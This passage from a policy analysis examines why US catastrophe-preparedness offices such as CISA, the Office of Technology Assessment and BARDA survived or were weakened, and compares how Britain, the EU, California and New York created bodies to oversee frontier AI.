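Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed dissolving the office and dividing its work among other parts of the department. That may have happened, since the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy lists the office as "no longer a separate entity", but no official confirmation has surfaced. Even if the office is gone, other parts of the department may still be running its detectors. In that case the country would have lost the official whose main job was to think about these weapons, which is harder to notice than the loss of the detection programs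 would be, though less serious.

CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, was a more ambitious creation. Until November 2018 it was a vaguely named headquarters unit of the Department of Homeland Security, the National Protection and Programs Directorate. The law that upgraded it made it comparable to the department's other agencies, such as the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, but gave it few new powers over companies, which helps explain why the law met little resistance.

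In November 2020 Trump dismissed CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims that fraud decided the presidential election. Republicans also objected to the agency's contacts with social media companies about false election claims. After Trump returned to office in 2025, CISA lost about a third of its roughly 3,400 employees through dismissals, buyouts and resignations. These losses came a few months after Americans learned that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies.

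The administration wanted to cut CISA's 2026 budget by about $500 million. Congressional negotiators settled on $2.6 billion, about $300 million less than before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). The cut would be around 60 percent as large as the administration proposed.

Lawmakers also tried to protect the remaining jobs. Nextgov reported in *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) that lawmakers used the statement accompanying the bill to tell CISA to keep as many employees as the bill paid for, and that they expected the agency to rehire. The instruction shows that congressional support is weakest on hiring, because Congress can fund a post but the executive branch has to fill it.

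A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up the January agreement. According to fedbudgetguy, the department shut down, and its funding law did not pass until 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. The delay affected CISA, which had no part in the dispute, because it shares a spending bill with the immigration agencies.

House Republicans have since proposed $2.4 billion for 2027, which Democrats call a $250 million cut, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. A Senate proposal would reportedly provide about $2.68 billion, slightly more than the agency received for 2026. Either amount would leave CISA large for a catastrophe office, so it is in no danger of ending up like the pandemic office. But it has less capacity than it had two years ago, and it cannot easily recruit experienced people to jobs that may disappear after the next election.

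### Congress's own technology advisers

Congress has also weakened one of its own offices, the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects such as acid rain, genetic engineering and nuclear proliferation for congressional committees from the early 1970s. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, which was supposed to keep it out of party politics. By 1995 it cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself.

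Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the following year. Their leaders said this would save money, but *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) reports that many Republicans also resented the office's expansion beyond its original charter into subjects such as health care. The Democratic majority had overlooked this expansion. Some conservatives also remembered a 1984 study for the office that cast doubt on whether President Reagan's planned missile defense could work.

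The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could revive the office with a single line in a spending bill. Members have tried several times. The House narrowly rejected an amendment to fund it in 2018. The next year the House, now under Democratic control, approved $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out.

By then other bodies were doing part of the job. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had been writing technology assessments since 2002 and set up a larger science team in 2019. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review Congress had requested, recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reopening the old office. The recommendation was sensible, but it shows why closures are hard to reverse. Once others have taken over some of the work, supporters of the old office have to show that the remaining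 gap justifies a separate institution.

### How politicians decide to close an agency

Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis's mathematical model of agency closures counts against the common claim that an agency guarding against rare disasters is most vulnerable when nothing happens. The model can seem to support that claim because it is about learning from rare events, but those events are the agency's own mistakes.

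The model begins with a politician who has just created an agency and does not know how good it is. The agency may "defect", meaning that it acts against her wishes, or it may fail at a task that both of them want done. She rarely hears about either. Carpenter and Lewis treat defections and failures as Poisson processes, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If an agency fails δ times a year on average, the chance of exactly *k* failures in *t* years is

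e^(−δt) (δt)^k / k!

An agency that fails once every ten years on average has a 67 percent chance of getting through a four-year presidential term without a failure. One that fails twice as often has a 45 percent chance. After four years without a failure, a politician therefore knows little about which kind of agency she has.

She does know how much damage the average agency causes its creators each year. She adds up the losses from her own agency, Z(t), and subtracts what an average agency would have cost her by then:

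S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here λ is the average yearly loss. She closes the agency the first time S rises above a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closure because closure is practically irreversible, so it is worth waiting for more evidence.

Suppose the average agency causes its creators a loss of one unit a year, and the politician closes an agency once its total losses exceed that average by more than five. An agency that causes a loss of four in its second year ends that year at 4 − 2 = 2, so it survives. If it causes two such losses by then, it reaches 8 − 2 = 6 and the politician closes it. Quiet years protect an agency in this model. After five of them its total is −5, so it would have to cause losses of more than ten at once to be in danger.

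Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on 398 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 227, or 57 percent, had closed by the end of the period. In an earlier article, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis put the share at 62 percent. The later figure is lower probably because it leaves out agencies that were meant to be temporary. The data broadly fit the model's prediction that the risk of closure starts low, rises while politicians learn, and then falls as the worst agencies disappear. The risk seems to peak about five years after an agency's creation, although the paper's conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate.

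An agency's risk of closure was over 60 percent higher when one party held both Congress and the presidency than under divided government. It was also higher, by a similar proportion, when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The estimates also imply that agencies created by statute faced about 65 percent less risk than those created by executive order. The statute itself probably explains only part of this difference, because Congress is more likely to pass laws for agencies that already have strong support.

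Large deficits made agencies less likely to be closed, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing employees and often has to move the work elsewhere. When money is short, politicians may prefer to keep the agency open.

The pandemic office fits the political findings well. It was two years old, its creators had lost power, and one party controlled the government. But Carpenter and Lewis would not count it as a closure, because they include only agencies that have formally ended. They acknowledge that an agency can be "effectively dead" after budget cuts but consider this rare. The pandemic office shows that an agency can stop working without any change in the law, so their figures are a minimum for how often this happens.

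A better argument that quiet years hurt preparedness offices is that they may convince a politician that a disaster is less likely than she thought. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the agency's benefits are fixed when she creates it. It is reasonable for her to lower her estimate, but not by much. Suppose she believes the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.5 percent, which averages 2.75 percent. Four years without a pandemic should lower her estimate to about 2.5 percent, and 20 years should lower it to about 1.8 percent. A careful politician might trim an office's budget after two decades without a pandemic, but she would have no reason to remove its staff after one election.

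The offices for pandemics and cybersecurity were weakened most right after a change of president, when both threats were active, so political turnover explains the timing much better than a long period of calm does. Politicians also have reason to neglect preparedness because voters rarely reward it.

### What protected BARDA

One catastrophe office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), has lasted for 20 years. Congress created it in December 2006, inside the Department of Health and Human Services. It pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for pandemics and biological, chemical or nuclear attacks. Few hospitals would buy a treatment for anthrax, so companies would not normally risk their own money on developing one.

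BARDA has recently received about $1 billion a year. Parts of the law that governs it lapsed in September 2023, but Congress kept funding it. In November 2026 KFF listed Gary Disbrow as BARDA's director, while the post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant.

BARDA might owe its survival to its contracts with companies or to products that the public can see. Some of the weakened offices had these advantages too:

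| Body | Companies with a stake in it | Visible product | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic office | Almost none | Little, mostly plans and advice | Lost all its staff by mid-2025 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Almost none | Published reports | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Weapons of mass destruction office | Makers of detectors | Detectors and air samplers | Reportedly no longer separate |
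| CISA | Cybersecurity contractors | Warnings and free security services | Lost about a third of its staff in 2025 |
| BARDA | Drug and vaccine makers | Approved vaccines and treatments | Still operating, but some projects canceled |

Companies' dependence on an office may protect it more than contracts and visible products, which were evidently not enough by themselves. A cybersecurity firm that loses work with CISA can sell to banks, and a maker of radiation detectors can keep its contract if another part of Homeland Security takes it over, but a company developing an anthrax treatment may have no other serious customer. Such companies have formed the Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition that lobbies Congress for BARDA's budget.

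BARDA also had successes that members of Congress could point to. For years it had supported a newer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used against a related disease, mpox, when it spread in the United States in 2022. During the COVID-19 pandemic, BARDA managed many of the government's contracts for vaccines and treatments. With so few offices to compare, nobody can say how much of its survival is due to these successes and how much to its industry. BARDA may also have survived because it sits in a department, where career staff stay on when a president leaves.

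BARDA's protection has limits. In August 2025 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, canceled or scaled back 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The most widely used COVID-19 shots in the United States are based on mRNA. BARDA kept its staff and most of its budget, but lost part of its ability to respond quickly to a new virus.

Industry support can also misdirect preparedness spending. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half the budget of the national emergency medical stockpile had gone to anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile is separate from BARDA but buys many of the products that BARDA helps develop. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had far too few masks, though it had plenty of anthrax vaccine.

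## How Britain, the European Union and US states created AI bodies

Other legislatures besides Congress have had to decide what to do about American AI companies. A British government with a majority doesn't face a filibuster, the European Union (EU) doesn't fund its regulators through twelve annual spending bills, and Democrats control both the legislature and the governorship in California and New York. Yet Britain still hasn't created an AI regulator, which suggests that American institutions alone don't explain the stall.

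### Britain's quick start

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models and gave it £100 million. That November, at an international summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It put the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so Parliament did not have to pass a law. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the department mentioned Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer the government had announced in September.

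The Biden administration founded CAISI the same month, also by executive decision, but CAISI got far less money. In Britain only ministers can propose public spending, and the House of Commons almost never refuses it. A prime minister can therefore usually fund a small office, while a president has to persuade the appropriators in Congress.

The British office changed its name to the AI Security Institute in 2025. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which comparisons of annual budgets leave out. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor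 unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say how many years this money must cover.

Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Most of the difference comes from the loan that CAISI received for this year and next. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the British institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million CAISI has this year with the loan and 8.9 times its regular $10 million. The Associated Press probably started from a slightly lower British figure.

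The larger ratio better reflects how much each legislature has committed, and the smaller one better reflects what the two offices can do this year. Neither seems to include the new £120 million. If Britain spent that over three years, the institute would have about $142 million a year, or 14 times CAISI's regular budget.

### Why Britain has no regulator

The institute has no legal power over AI companies. This was already a problem in 2024, when a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let it test their models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The Labour government elected that July agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI, and said it would consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models and give the institute a statutory basis, as the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government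 publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* explains. The planned bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

No bill followed. When asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The White House took much the same position on sector regulators in its March 2026 framework. The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

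In November a second committee agreed that Britain needs a new law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute early access to models or news of incidents, or guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the government is under pressure from its own party.

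The committee would keep the regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would provide evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies might speak more openly to the institute's testers, who could not punish them. But the regulator would depend on the institute for much of its technical knowledge, as the new under secretary in the FRONTIER Act might depend on CAISI.

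Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats in 2024, and a British government with a majority controls most of the Commons' time, so Labour could have passed an AI law if ministers had agreed on one. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. British newspapers had reported in February 2025 that ministers delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

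Britain also has less to gain from acting alone, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model from British customers but could not stop a laboratory in California from training it.

This may be why Prime Minister Andy Burnham is putting more effort into diplomacy. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign an agreement on it in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and has offered companies the institute's help with independent testing. Downing Street also promises to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the statement doesn't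 mention a bill on frontier models.

The AI Security Institute has Prime Minister Burnham's attention. The government's page for the institute now places it in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, one of the institute's leaders, would be its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Burnham also had the institute publish its letter briefing him on AI's growing risks. By contrast, CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, has not published its assessments of particular models since the summer.

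A later prime minister can undo what an earlier one set up. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". His written statement to the UK Parliament also said that the institute's work did not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Burnham's reorganization of the science department worried some members of the House of Lords. Computer Weekly reported that one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, said such changes take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. Still, a Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour government has expanded it. The American pandemic office, by contrast, lost its whole staff within six months of a change of party, even though it had a statute.

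### The EU's law and its AI Office

The EU began with a law, the AI Act, which its executive arm, the European Commission, proposed in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as the French company Mistral. The final law kept a lighter version of the rules.

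The Commission set up the AI Office to enforce the AI Act by its own decision on 24 January 2024, about six months before the act entered into force, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Negotiators had already agreed on the act's main terms, so the office could hire people for duties that were about to become law, a certainty that CAISI has never had.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to investigate and punish providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe €600 million.

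The act's strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same threshold, but the European law lets developers keep training and selling these models as long as they assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Enforcement usually starts with a request for documents. If the response is inadequate, the AI Office can demand access to the model and test it or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, and the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Until August the EU had to rely on companies' goodwill for much of this. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model after revealing what it could do, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff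 members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Fines will probably take much longer. The Commission must first give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. It opened a case against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. Advocacy groups have asked the AI Office to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

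The office may not have enough people to do that. Pisonero Hernández, citing a reply by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament, reported that it employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Touzet counts only about 35 people working on enforcement. Both figures can be right, because the office also promotes European AI research and helps businesses adopt the technology. Critics of the Commerce Department's role in overseeing AI could also object to combining promotion with enforcement here. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has started to expand the staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission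 Expands Staffing*.

European taxpayers fund the EU's AI Office. The Commission charges large online platforms for their supervision under a separate law, but the AI Act contains no such fee. The office therefore competes with the rest of the Commission for posts, much as CAISI competes with the rest of NIST.

In 2026 the EU loosened the act, postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, by at least 16 months. But it left the office's powers over general-purpose models in place. Changing those powers would be hard because it would require another law, which would have to go through the same slow process as the act. The Commission would have to propose it, and both the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it.

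### What California and New York enacted

California came close to creating an AI oversight body in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, originally called for a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have received developers' safety certifications and charged them fees. Anthropic and others objected to a new regulator. In August the bill's supporters replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. The board would have updated the bill's thresholds and issued guidance for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that the bill judged models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public false confidence.

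A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which created no regulator. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow them. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement too.

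Existing California offices do the work, so the money comes from their ordinary budgets. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

New York went further by creating an office with power to make and enforce rules. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without an office to run it. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, narrowed developers' duties, bringing them closer to California's. It also added the office, which gave the bill's supporters a way to have the rules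 refined later without another vote.

The new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it reports to the head of that department, so it is not independent. Large developers had to start registering in November 2026, and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The office will enforce some of the law, and the state's attorney general will enforce the rest.

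AI companies will probably pay for New York's new office. The state's Department of Financial Services already recovers most of its costs through charges on the companies it supervises, which New York law calls assessments. Government Technology reported that the new office "will assess large frontier developers", which could mean evaluating them or charging them. Only a few companies are large enough to qualify, so each could owe a noticeable amount, though very little compared with the cost of training a model.

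Other states also rely on existing departments. When Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, it left enforcement to the department that already licenses therapists. This is cheaper than setting up a new agency, and there is no new head to confirm. But bank supervisors and emergency planners must learn about AI models from scratch. They also have no right to classified nuclear knowledge, so a state office cannot replace federal testing.

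A federal law could override parts of both state laws. New York has partly prepared for this, since its office can accept reports made under federal rules in place of those the state requires, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is an important ally of the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

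### Where the comparison with Congress breaks down

The four governments made different trades between speed and power.

| Government | Time taken | Who pays | Strongest power | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 7 months from taskforce to institute | Taxpayers, £66 million a year | None, tests by consent | A minister's decision |
| EU | 5 years and 3 months from proposal to power to fine | Taxpayers, through the EU budget | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, removal of a model from the market | Too few enforcement staff |
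| California | 19 months from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 | Taxpayers, through existing offices | Penalties of up to $1 million a violation | A federal law |
| New York | About 18 months from the legislature's vote to full effect | Probably developers | Rules specific to AI, with penalties | A federal law |

Congress could not simply copy any of these bodies. Britain's institute got its money because a prime minister leads both the government and the majority that votes on the government's spending. If Trump asked for $100 million for CAISI and Congress agreed, the United States would have a strong testing office but no regulator, as Britain does now.

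European lawmakers also had an easier political choice, because most of the companies they regulate are American. A fine on OpenAI eliminates few European jobs and hurts few European shareholders. Members of Congress, by contrast, would be regulating an industry that employs their constituents and, through the stock market, supports many of their pensions. When a rule threatened developers in their own countries, France and Germany took a position closer to the White House's.

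Several of the leading developers are based in California, yet the state passed a law despite lobbying by many of the same companies that lobby Congress. This is the best evidence that neither the subject nor the industry makes legislation impossible. But Democrats in California and New York did not need Republican votes, and even so, Governors Newsom and Hochul, who could veto the bills, secured weaker duties than the original sponsors wanted. Democrats in Congress will have to win over four Republican senators and then bargain with a president who is less sympathetic than either governor.

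These four cases also influenced one another, so they are weaker evidence than independent experiments would be. New York copied California's definitions, and British ministers reportedly watched Washington before deciding their own policy. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as the two state laws. Large developers that already report to California, New York and the EU would find some of the bill's paperwork familiar, so they would have less to lose from similar federal duties than they did in 2023. The bill's emergency power to stop a model would still be new to them in the United States.
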